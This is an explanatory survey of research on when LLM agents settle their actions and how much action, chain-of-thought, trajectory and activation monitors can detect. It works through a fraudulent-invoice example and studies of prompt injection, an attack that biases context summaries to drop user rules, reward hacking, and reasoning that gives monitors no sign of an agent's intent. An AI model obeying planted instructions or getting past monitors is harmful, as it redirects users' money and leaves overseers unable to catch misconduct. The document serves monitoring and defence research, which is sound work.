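# When LLM agents make their decisions, and how much of this monitors can see

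## How an LLM agent acts and what a monitor can read

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop, in which it reads text, reasons, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and reads the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer mail, do research and handle money. Monitors, which are often language models themselves, check what agents do and try to stop harmful or mistaken acts. In a log, such an act appears as a single line, such as a request to transfer money. But the transfer may have become almost certain much earlier, because of a document the agent opened, a plan from the start of the run, or computation that left no text. A monitor that looks only at the transfer can't detect these earlier causes.

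Suppose a user asks an assistant agent to pay a plumber's bill of £240. The user's mailbox contains the invoice, which lists an account ending in 11, and a later message from a fraudster saying the plumber now uses an account ending in 72. The agent sends the money to the account ending in 72.

### One step of the loop

A step is one round of the loop, from reading the context to receiving the result of the tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads to produce its next output. For Codex, this includes standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's message. The model receives the context as tokens, which are words and pieces of words coded as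 integers. The intermediate numbers the network computes from these tokens are called activations, or hidden states.

The model produces new text from this computation, one token at a time. Current models usually begin with a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. They then write either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. The model can write the call but not execute it, so the harness executes it, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The full sequence of steps in one run is called the trajectory.

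To pay the plumber, the agent might search the mailbox in its first step, open a message in its second, and write a few sentences of reasoning and request the transfer in its third. A monitor can block the payment between the request and its execution.

*RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, puts the loop into two expressions:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

oₜ ~ P(· | hₜ, aₜ)

At step t the model, written π, draws a response aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the context hₜ. The environment P then returns an observation oₜ, such as a search result or the bank's confirmation. The sign ~ stands for random sampling, so the same context can lead to the account ending in 11 in one run and the account ending in 72 in another. A claim that an agent "has decided" is therefore a claim about probabilities. Past events can affect the next response only through hₜ. An instruction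 from last week has an effect only if its text, or some trace of it, is still in the context or in a file that the agent opens again.

### Four places where the wrong payment can be settled

An agent can make a decision in an earlier turn and keep it in a written plan. Codex, for example, has a tool that only updates a task plan, and the plan's text stays in the context for later steps. If the bill-paying agent wrote at the start that it would use the newest payment details in the mailbox, following that plan leads almost automatically to the wrong account once the forged message arrives.

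Losing an earlier turn can also affect what an agent does. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, and long runs outgrow it. The usual remedy is compaction. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes it, the agent pauses while a language model writes a summary, then resumes with the summary in place of the original context. A long run may go through many compactions, each condensing the previous summary and everything added since. If a summary omits a user's instruction never to pay a new account without asking, later steps proceed as though the user had never written it.

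Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often compaction drops such rules. In one test, agents had to rebuild a command-line program from its executable and documentation under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation that derives from the original or wraps it. The rules appeared only in the first user message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three, and about two were missing after the tenth compaction. The test covered only two programs, and results varied a good deal between models. But the pattern was similar in real sessions between users and coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

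The loss barely affected task scores. For the two models with context windows of a million tokens, earlier and more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to performance. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to reread its own files, whereas the user's prohibitions often exist only in the conversation. An agent may still behave well after losing a rule, but an attacker can make such losses more likely. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that biases the summary to leave out a legitimate constraint. With this attack, the fraudster in the bill-paying example could remove the user's rule from the summary instead of telling the agent to break it.

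**A retrieved document.** Retrieval means fetching text from a mailbox, a website or a file and placing it in the context. The model then reads the forged notice in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. If the search ranks the notice first and the agent opens nothing else, the correct account number never enters the context, and the model cannot recover it by reasoning carefully. A genuine but out-of-date invoice can have the same effect.

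**The reasoning.** If the agent opens both messages, it may not have settled on an account when it starts to write. In its CoT, it might compare the dates, pass over the unfamiliar sender address and conclude that the newer details replace the older ones. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so writing that the plumber has changed banks makes the agent more likely to use the account ending in 72 in everything that follows.

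**Computation before any text.** The model processes the whole context before it writes the first word of reasoning. By then, its activations may favour the account ending in 72 so strongly that the CoT only supplies reasons for choosing it. A CoT that did settle the choice could be word for word the same, so researchers need more than a transcript to find where the decision was made.

### What each monitor reads

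Monitors differ in the evidence they receive and in the earliest moment at which they can intervene.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it could find in the bill case | When it can stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action monitor | Tool calls and outputs, without the reasoning | A transfer of £240 to the account ending in 72 | After the agent requests the transfer and before the harness executes it |
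| CoT monitor | The agent's written reasoning, often together with its actions | A sentence saying that a new message changed the account | From the moment the sentence appears |
| Trajectory monitor | A run, or its beginning, as a whole | An old invoice, a message from an unknown address, then a transfer to the new account | During the run, if it reads along; never, if it reads only finished logs |
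| Activation monitor | Numbers inside the network | A high score for a property such as following a stranger's instructions | Possibly before any reasoning text appears |

This timing holds only if the harness waits for the monitor's verdict. An overnight review of logs would find the transfer after the money had gone, though it could still catch a bad draft that nobody had sent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes blocking actions before they cause harm as a core approach to AI safety. It notes that this job is now commonly given to an LLM that reviews the agent's actions, its CoT or both.

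Developers also combine monitors in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal system, which starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Researchers build one by recording activations in cases with and without the property, then fitting the classifier to tell them apart. Reward hacking is when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect it fast enough for real-time use. Probes are also used in the safeguards of leading models, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), but the systems it covers look for misuse by people, not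 misconduct by the model.

Researchers often grade probes and other monitors by AUC, the chance that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe for wrong payments has an AUC of 0.9, it scores the wrong payment higher in nine out of ten pairs of one wrong and one correct payment. An operator can't predict the number of alarms from AUC alone. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, a monitor that catches 90% of wrong payments and flags 1% of correct ones raises about a hundred false alarms for each real catch.

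Access limits all of this in practice. Only someone who runs the model can record its activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet normally depends on the provider for that. The company may not see the CoT either. In the Codex exchange that Bolin documents, the customer's software receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Other services may show no reasoning at all. In these cases, a customer's CoT monitor reads a summary at best and misses whatever the summary leaves out. Codex's newer form of compaction also returns an encrypted item, so a customer cannot open it to check whether a rule about new accounts survived.

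### The case for reading the chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for CoT monitoring. It is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations. It describes an automated monitor that reads the CoT and other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions. The developer can then block the agent's response, replace it with a safer action or review it in more depth.

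Korbak and colleagues argue that when developers train a reasoning model by rewarding only the final result, the training does not directly push the CoT to look harmless. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would penalise in an answer, including an intention to misbehave. They give two reasons, which they call necessity and propensity, to expect such content to appear.

Necessity follows from the Transformer architecture, which nearly all leading models use. While the network computes a token, information moves through its layers in one direction, so a late layer's result can reach an earlier layer only through a token the model writes. A sufficiently long chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the last, therefore has to pass through the text. The CoT serves as working memory, and people can by default understand it because models learn from human language. Propensity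 is weaker. Models often reason in the open even on tasks that do not require it. The paper cites models that were caught exploiting flaws or following planted instructions and had said so in their CoT. One wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

An action monitor would have seen only the transfer in that example. But the argument is weaker in the bill case, because choosing between two account numbers is easy and needs no long chain of reasoning. The model doesn't have to write its reasons down, so a monitor has to rely on its habit of doing so. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous acts need little reasoning, especially as people give agents more high-stakes work, and that the text may look benign while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations. They recommend CoT monitoring only as an addition to other safeguards.

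They called the opportunity fragile because changes in training or architecture could end it. For example, training might reward reasoning for looking acceptable, or models with new architectures might reason at length without text. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar warning but allows that directly supervising the reasoning could be worth some loss of visibility.

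By late 2026 there was evidence that monitorability was eroding. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models reason without a CoT and how far they can control what their CoT contains. Stronger base models did better without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the CoT. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor through their CoT as they grow more capable. Taylor and colleagues also report, from AISI's pre-release tests, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

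### When, how visibly and why

Discussions of an agent's "decision" often conflate three questions: when the outcome became fixed, when an observer could have read it, and whether the agent's stated reason was the real one. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

Researchers use resampling to find when an agent makes a decision. They rerun the agent many times from the same point and count how often the outcome changes. If half the runs restarted after the mailbox search pay the wrong account, and nearly all those restarted after the agent opens the forged message do so, then opening the message made the wrong payment much more likely. Commitment is the point after which reruns seldom change the outcome.

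How early a monitor can detect a decision depends on what it reads. A monitor that reads only actions may not detect the wrong account until the agent requests the transfer, while a CoT monitor may detect it a paragraph earlier and a probe earlier still. Early detection does not prove that the outcome was fixed, because the agent might write that it will use the new account, then telephone the plumber to check and change course. A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction and checking whether behaviour changes. If steering along the probe's direction moves payments from one account to the other, the direction can influence the choice, although strong steering may also disturb the model in ways that never occur in normal use.

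Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer or action. Suppose the agent writes that it chose the account ending in 72 because the message was newer. If it would have chosen the same account with the dates reversed, the explanation is doubtful, even if it sounds sensible.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability, a separate property, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a narrower definition from earlier work: "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". Under this definition, the same run can be easy to monitor for one property and hard for another. For example, the reasoning may include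 which account the agent will pay but contain no sign that a stranger's message prompted the choice. An unfaithful CoT can still be useful. If the agent names the new account but gives a false reason for choosing it, a monitor with access to the user's rule has enough information to hold the payment and ask about it.

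## Rerunning an agent to find when it decided

A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in an email, web page or document so that an agent will follow it instead of the user's request. Some monitors look for a hijack when the agent reads the planted text, on the assumption that reading it settles the outcome. Benchmarks make the same assumption when they run each attack once and count the successes. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by replaying runs up to the step where the agent reads the injection, then letting the agent continue from there several times.

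If reading the text settles the outcome, all the reruns should end the same way. If only some end in the harmful act, the outcome was settled later, and a defence may still have time to prevent the act.

### Replaying a run up to the injection

The experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates everyday services in four suites: banking, slack (a team chat), workspace (email, calendar and files) and travel. Each attack pairs a user's request with an injection in a tool's output. In the default attack, the injection is written to look like a message from the user.

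In each logged run where the agent had read an injection, Jia and colleagues found the first step whose context contained it. They call the context at that step the exposure state. To restart from it, they repeat the recorded tool calls inside AgentDojo, which restores the simulated accounts and mailboxes to their condition at that step, and check that the rebuilt prompt matches the logged one byte for byte. The agent then continues until the run ends, and its tool calls take effect. Two reruns from the same exposure state therefore differ only in what happens after it.

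The main agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model whose CoT users can switch on or off. It was rerun eight times from each state without a CoT and four times with one. A rerun counts as complying if the agent makes a tool call that changes something and includes one of the attacker's details, such as an account number. AgentDojo's own, stricter test requires the agent to achieve the attacker's entire goal, so a transfer to the attacker with the wrong subject line fails. The main result holds under both definitions.

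### The share that reading settles

Let p(s) be the probability that the agent complies from exposure state s, and y the overall compliance rate. Outcomes are either 1 or 0, so their variance is y(1 − y). The law of total variance divides this into two parts:

y(1 − y) = Var[p(s)] + E[p(s)(1 − p(s))]

Var[p(s)] measures how much compliance rates differ from state to state. The other term is the average variance among reruns of the same state. Jia and colleagues define the read-time share V as the part that lies between states:

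V = Var[p(s)] / (y(1 − y))

Suppose four states have compliance rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The overall rate is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Each state's rate is 0.4 from the average, so Var[p(s)] = 0.16 and V = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The remaining 36% of the variance comes from reruns that start from the same state but end differently.

V limits how well any monitor can predict, at the moment of reading, whether the agent will comply. Every rerun from the exposure state starts with the same context and activations, so neither can explain why one rerun complied and another resisted.

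V also depends on which states the benchmark contains. If all four states had a rate of 0.9, each run would be just as predictable as before, but V would be 0 because the states would no longer differ. V is a poor guide when an agent complies almost always or almost never.

Researchers observe only a few reruns per state, which inflates the apparent differences between states. If every state had a true rate of 0.5 and was rerun four times, some states would still show four compliances and others none, and the uncorrected V would average about 0.25 instead of 0. Jia and colleagues use an estimator that removes this error.

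### What changes when the agent reasons

Without a CoT, Qwen3-8B's V was 0.91 across the four suites. On banking, reruns complied 97% of the time from states whose original run had complied, and 6% of the time from the other states. With a CoT, V fell to 0.62 (95% interval for the drop, 0.22 to 0.38), and the proportion of mixed states, those whose reruns disagree, rose from 7% to 28%.

Sampling settings don't explain the change, although Qwen3's developers recommend slightly different ones for the two modes. Using the reasoning mode's settings without a CoT left V almost unchanged on banking, at 0.90 against 0.91. The amount of text doesn't explain the change either. When Jia and colleagues tried an attack that openly tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions, the agent reasoned for about as long as it did under the default attack (a median of 1,202 tokens against 1,145), but V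 stayed at 0.88 on banking, compared with 0.66 under the default attack.

They suggest that the agent deliberates when it faces two requests that both seem to come from the user, whereas an open override gives it little to deliberate about. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it causally.

The other models show that the Qwen3-8B result is not a general law.

| Agent | Suites | Compliance, CoT off → on | V, CoT off → on |
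|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four | 42% → 32% | 0.91 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% → 69% | 0.81 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% → 51% | 0.53 → 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and slack | 62% → 80% | 0.52 → 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and slack | 13% → 12% | 0.25 → 0.25 |

Reasoning made the Qwen3 models safer but made Nemotron and Gemini more likely to obey the attacker. The drop in V is also less certain outside Qwen3-8B. The interval for Gemini includes no change, and the interval for Qwen3-14B includes no change under the study's own definition of compliance but not under AgentDojo's.

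A low V is not in itself evidence of deliberation, because an agent whose actions depend largely on chance will also have one. SmolLM3 was this erratic, and its V was 0.25 even without a CoT. In one run it stated that the injected request had nothing to do with its task, then sent money to the attacker in its next call. To show that reasoning contributes to the decision, researchers have to look inside the reasoning.

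### No early warning in the context

In some earlier testbeds, a probe partway through the context could already predict which runs would comply, so there seemed to be a window before any reasoning. Jia and colleagues traced this to the order of the text. Agents usually receive their list of tools at the start of the context, so a newly read injection sits almost at the end. With this order, the probe reached full accuracy on banking only at the last token, and in 29% of the complying runs the agent acted in the same step in which it read the injection.

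When the researchers moved the tool list to after the newest tool output, the injection ended about a quarter of the way through the context, and the probe was close to full accuracy 30% of the way through. Compliance with the injection also fell, from 48% to 29%. A monitor that gives early warning in a testbed with this layout may give none in an ordinary agent, and the testbed may also make the agent look safer than it is.

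### Cutting the reasoning partway

To follow the decision through the CoT, Jia and colleagues returned to the mixed states. They cut each rerun's reasoning at 30%, 50% or 70% of its length, made the agent continue from the cut, and sampled four continuations. Let q(f) be the share of continuations that comply after a fraction f of a rerun's reasoning. The determined share is

D(f) = Σ Var[q(f)] / Σ p(s)(1 − p(s))

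The variance is among reruns of the same state, and both sums are over the mixed states. As with V, the estimate corrects for the small number of continuations.

Suppose an agent complies in half the reruns of a state. If every partial CoT leads to compliance half the time, the text so far has not made either outcome more likely, and D is 0. If half the partial CoTs always lead to compliance and the other half never do, D is 1.

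Reading settles V of the total variance, and the reasoning so far settles D(f) of what was left. The total decided is therefore

V + (1 − V)D(f)

In the example with four states, V was 0.64. If half the reasoning fixes 0.55 of the remaining 0.36, the total is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.55, or about 0.84.

For Qwen3-8B on banking, D was 0.36 at 30% of the reasoning, 0.55 at 50% and 0.62 at 70%. The suite's V was 0.66, so the total decided rose from 0.66 at the moment of reading to 0.78, 0.84 and 0.87 at those points. The slack results were similar. Qwen3-14B's D rose less evenly, hardly changing between 30% and 50% (0.30 and 0.32) and then reaching 0.66 at 70%. The agents therefore did not all commit at the same point in their reasoning.

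The result helps test whether the CoT only justifies a choice the network has already made. Reruns of one state start from identical activations, and a continuation receives only the tokens of the earlier reasoning. If different partial CoTs lead to different compliance rates, the tokens must have changed the outcome. So in the mixed states, reading the input did not fully determine the decision. The result doesn't show that the tokens influenced the agent through their ordinary meaning, or that a person could read the decision in them.

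Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning without rewriting it. Investigators of the Claude Mythos 5 incident also resampled from edited transcripts, which can test the effect of a particular piece of text.

### Reruns of coding agents

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied resampling to agents that fail at software tasks. They restarted failed runs from many of the steps and measured how often the agent then succeeded. In a failed run, the chance of success starts at the task's normal success rate and ends at zero, so the drops add up to that rate. If the rate is 0.5 and one step lowers the chance from 0.45 to 0.10, that step accounts for 0.35/0.5, or 70%, of the loss.

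The main agent, Qwen3.6-27B, had 47 usable failures. In 17 of them, a single drop accounted for at least half the loss in the chance of success, while in the other 30 the loss was spread over several steps. The largest drop usually came early, at a median of about 28% of the way through the run. In one failure, it came at the sixth step, when a file search turned the agent towards the wrong class and successful restarts fell from 9 in 32 to none in 32.

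Language models that read the same transcripts rarely found these points. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run, and only 7 of 188 answers matched the step where the chance of success fell most. At about two thirds of the marked steps that the researchers tested, the chance of success didn't fall at all.

But the reruns couldn't reliably identify a single step either. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure recovered the exact step only 28% of the time, even with hundreds of continuations per run. Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more dependable. They define it as the earliest step from which the upper confidence bound on success stays below 15%.

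A restart late in a run also has fewer steps left, so success can become less likely even if the agent has made no further mistake. When Shen and colleagues restored the full step budget for ten runs, the largest drop in the chance of success stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the other four.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a related error in studies of mathematical reasoning. Researchers cut a CoT at successive points and look for where continuations begin to succeed, which they interpret as a breakthrough. Often the continuations succeeded because the remaining work had become short enough to fit within the token limit. Bulut compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 problem-model pairs met the criteria for a partial solution whose value a fresh attempt could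 not match. Budget matters less in the injection study because following an injection often takes only one or a few calls.

### Comparing runs that start from the same place

Researchers usually calculate a monitor's AUC over all their runs together, which gives a pooled AUC. Each pair it compares consists of a complying and a resisting run. With κ the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same state, the pooled figure breaks down as

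AUC(pooled) = κ · AUC(within) + (1 − κ) · AUC(between)

The within-state AUC compares only runs that share a starting point. A monitor that sees nothing after the exposure state gives runs that share one the same score, so its within-state AUC is exactly 0.5.

The example with four states shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each state has ten reruns, and a monitor scores each run by its state's compliance rate without looking at the run itself. There are 20 complying and 20 resisting runs, which make 400 pairs. The monitor ranks 324 pairs correctly and 4 wrongly, and ties on 72. Counting ties as half, its pooled AUC is 0.90. It reaches this AUC only by identifying which states are dangerous. It can't tell which runs from the same state will go wrong, because it gives them all the same score.

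*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in tests of monitors that predict whether an agent will fail. In its main collections of runs, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to compute a pooled AUC compared runs from different tasks or models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 pooled on one collection, but 0.500 within tasks. Early monitors that read the current run scored about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. In simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93.

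Bulut reports a similar case for probes on reasoning models. A close reconstruction of a published probe, which reads activations after the first four tokens, had a pooled AUC of 0.849, but its AUC was 0.496, about chance, when comparing only attempts at the same problem.

Pooled AUC is still useful for ranking situations, such as when a company wants to know which tasks need human approval. It is misleading as evidence that a monitor can predict what the current run will do.

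### How close monitors come to the ceiling

A monitor may have a low within-state AUC because it is weak or because the agent has not decided yet. Jia and colleagues distinguish these cases with a decision ceiling, the highest expected within-state AUC that any monitor could achieve from the context and the reasoning so far.

Suppose two reruns from the same state have true chances q₁ and q₂ of complying, given their partial CoTs. The chance that the first complies and the second resists is q₁(1 − q₂), and the chance of the reverse is q₂(1 − q₁). The difference is q₁ − q₂, so ranking the run with the higher chance first gives the best average result possible from the same text. The researchers estimate these chances from the four continuations, and the noise in so few samples lowers the measured ceiling, so a good monitor can score slightly above it.

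Each CoT monitor was a language model that received the injected instruction and the partial CoT, then estimated the probability that the agent would comply. Jia and colleagues chose two weak monitors in advance, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning, and later added three stronger ones. The table gives within-state AUCs for Qwen3-8B on banking.

| Monitor | 30% of reasoning | 50% | 70% |
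|---|---|---|---|
| Decision ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, reads CoT | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek without reasoning, reads CoT | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5, reads CoT | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reads CoT | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek with reasoning, reads CoT | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Probe on activations | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5, judges simulated calls | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

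30% of the way through the reasoning, the weak monitors were guessing, although the text already contained a good deal of information about the outcome. The researchers had predicted that these monitors would reach 0.70 by then, but they did not. The prompt was part of the problem. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to predict the agent's next call before giving a probability, the gap between its score and the ceiling on banking fell by more than half.

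The strong monitors were significantly below the ceiling in only 3 of 18 comparisons. They may have fallen short in some of the other 15 too, because with 32 to 39 mixed states per setting, the test can miss sizeable gaps, such as GPT-5's 0.67 against a ceiling of 0.78. The researchers also told all the CoT monitors what the injection asked for, an advantage a real monitor would lack.

Another advance prediction was that probes would beat text monitors in the first 20% of the reasoning. It failed in all five settings, where probes did about as well as a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The comparison covers runs from the same state once reasoning has begun, whereas other work has probed activations before it starts.

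The monitor that judges simulated calls samples several continuations of the agent from a chosen point in its reasoning and shows a judge the tool calls each one makes. The judge also sees the user's request and the tool output containing the injection, but is not told which instruction was injected. With GPT-5 as judge, this lookahead monitor came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the ceiling on average in each setting.

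The lookahead monitor used the same four continuations from which the researchers had calculated the ceiling, so a judge that recognises planted calls should come close to that ceiling almost automatically. GPT-4o often could not tell planted calls from requested ones and fell 0.17 to 0.38 short. When told what the injection was, it came within 0.06. The method helps mainly because judging concrete actions is easier than interpreting ambiguous reasoning.

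Rerunning an agent also takes more compute than CoT monitoring. A check with four continuations requires four partial reruns of the agent and four calls to the judge, while a CoT monitor needs one call. Continuations that last several turns need a sandbox, a sealed copy of the environment in which payments and messages have no real effect. Checking only the tool calls in the current turn takes less compute and needs no sandbox, but it misses agents that comply a few turns later.

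When GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.8 judged the agent's actual calls, the AUC was 0.97 to 1.00. Jia and colleagues note that waiting for the actual call leaves no time to intervene, although a harness that waits for the verdict can still block the call. Earlier detection is more useful for bringing the agent back to its task, or when the harness cannot wait.

### When the text gives no sign

In one banking run, the injection asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It had not mentioned a password or the injected text. The agent then changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations. Every CoT monitor gave this half of the reasoning a score near zero, while the lookahead judges, which were shown the calls in the continuations,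 rated it almost certain that the agent would comply.

This is one selected case, and four continuations can't prove that the agent had committed itself. The run came from a mixed state, so at least one rerun had resisted. If the agent complied three times in four from that state regardless of what it wrote, all four continuations would comply by chance about 32% of the time. But whether or not the agent had committed itself, the CoT gave a reader no evidence that it would comply. This also happened in other runs. On slack, 30% of the way through the reasoning, two strong monitors both gave low scores to nine runs that complied along with all their continuations, and six of these had not yet mentioned the injection.

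The weak monitors also missed evidence that was there. In another banking run, the agent treated the injection as a note from the user and wavered between the two requests. That run and its four continuations redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker, yet both weak monitors gave the lowest possible score. In a third run, the agent wondered whether the attacker's account number was a typo. All three strong monitors flagged this, but neither weak monitor did.

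An agent's mention of an injection does not reliably predict that it will comply. On banking tasks, the agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it complied, but also in nearly half of the runs where it resisted. A monitor that raised an alarm at every mention would interrupt many runs in which the agent was about to resist.

### One run is a poor label

If an agent complies with probability p, two runs give the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.9 this is 0.82, and for p = 0.7 it is 0.58. At 0.7, a researcher needs nine runs for the majority result to match the more likely outcome at least 90% of the time.

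Jia and colleagues found that two runs of Qwen3-8B from the same state agreed in 93% to 99% of cases without a CoT and in 68% to 94% with one, depending on the suite. For Nemotron, adding a CoT lowered agreement from 95% to 65%. Low agreement is not always due to reasoning, since two Gemini runs agreed only 77% of the time without a CoT and 81% with one.

Overall compliance rates are much steadier than individual labels, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But when the difference between two rates is small, a comparison can still show it in the wrong direction. On travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance by 4.6 percentage points, but 14% of comparisons with one run per task would have shown an increase. Developers also use individual labels to train and score monitors. In some settings, about a fifth of single-run labels recorded the less likely outcome, so even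 a monitor that knew the true probabilities would appear to make mistakes.

Results also vary between repeated runs on other benchmarks. In *AgentLens* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 ran 32 test scenarios five times with the same setup. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

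Some outcomes remain open until the last step. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), researchers sampled the final diagnosis in simulated medical consultations ten times, keeping everything before the final turn fixed. For the three main agents, only 40% to 61% of consultations gave the same outcome each time. In 17% to 34%, the same history led to both right and wrong diagnoses often enough that the researchers classed it as ambiguous. A monitor with a complete record of everything before the final turn couldn't have predicted the result in these cases.

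In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend publishing a measure of this instability alongside accuracy. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variance that lies between tasks. It is the same ratio as V, with tasks in place of exposure states. On the hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark for agents that use tools, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. They found that estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per task on structured questions but needed at least 32 on complex reasoning.

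### How far the injection results reach

All of Jia and colleagues' figures come from AgentDojo, mostly from small models that often obey injections, and stronger models obey them less often. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attack success rates across 13 frontier models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

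At such rates, a few reruns per state would rarely find a mixed state, and estimates of V and D would be very uncertain. Jia and colleagues had this problem with DeepSeek-v4-flash, which complied once in 120 reruns. To apply the method to stronger agents, researchers will need better attacks or many more reruns. The value of 0.62 for Qwen3-8B is weak evidence of how these agents decide.

Jia and colleagues wrote down four claims in advance. The claims about context layout and the drop in V held, but those about weak monitors and early probes failed. The researchers added the partial-CoT experiments, the strong monitors and the lookahead monitor afterwards to explain the failures, so these results need a fresh test. The exposure states also came from runs of Qwen3-8B without a CoT, so the other models, and Qwen3-8B with its CoT on, continued from a history they had not written.

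They cut the reasoning only in the step where the agent reads the injection. On slack, the agent often complied several turns later, so part of the decision may have formed in reasoning they never cut. The cuts are also fractions of the final length, which isn't available to a live monitor. When length was measured in tokens, the strong CoT monitors reached an AUC of about 0.77 after 256 tokens on slack but needed 1,024 tokens to pass 0.80 on banking, where the median CoT was 1,432 tokens long.

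Outsiders can measure V for a model they use through an API by running it repeatedly from the same context. They can measure D and the decision ceiling only if the provider lets them resume the model partway through its reasoning. Jia and colleagues could not access Gemini's reasoning text through its API, so they could show that the outcomes were still undecided after Gemini had finished reading, but not when they were settled.

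## How early steps and retrieved evidence settle a run

In the injection experiments, the researchers knew which document carried the attacker's instruction and could restart the agent from there. Most failed runs have no such known starting point. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, because each action affects what it reads next.

Suppose the agent paying the plumber searches the mailbox for "plumber invoice" and finds the genuine invoice first. If it had searched for "plumber bank details", the forged notice might have come first. Both queries are sensible, and after either one the agent opens the top result, copies the account number and requests the transfer. Each of these steps is reasonable given the one before, so a monitor that judges each call only in light of the previous one would flag nothing, even though the query has already made one of the two payments much more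 likely. The outcome is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order in which the agent finds information as well as on what the mailbox contains.

### Where repeated runs first differ

Two runs of the same agent on the same task usually begin to differ almost immediately. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran three models ten times per task with each combination of two harnesses and two temperatures. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely one. With the simpler harness, pairs of runs typically wrote different tokens within the first 1% of the run. For one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference was at the fifth token with the recommended temperature and the 56th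 with temperature 0. Rounding errors, which vary with the hardware and how the server groups requests, cause runs to differ even at temperature 0.

One pair of runs at temperature 0 shows how a small difference can grow. Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. Then the model wrote in one run that it would search for the class, and in the other that it would check Django's source code. In the first run, it searched a single file whose path it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

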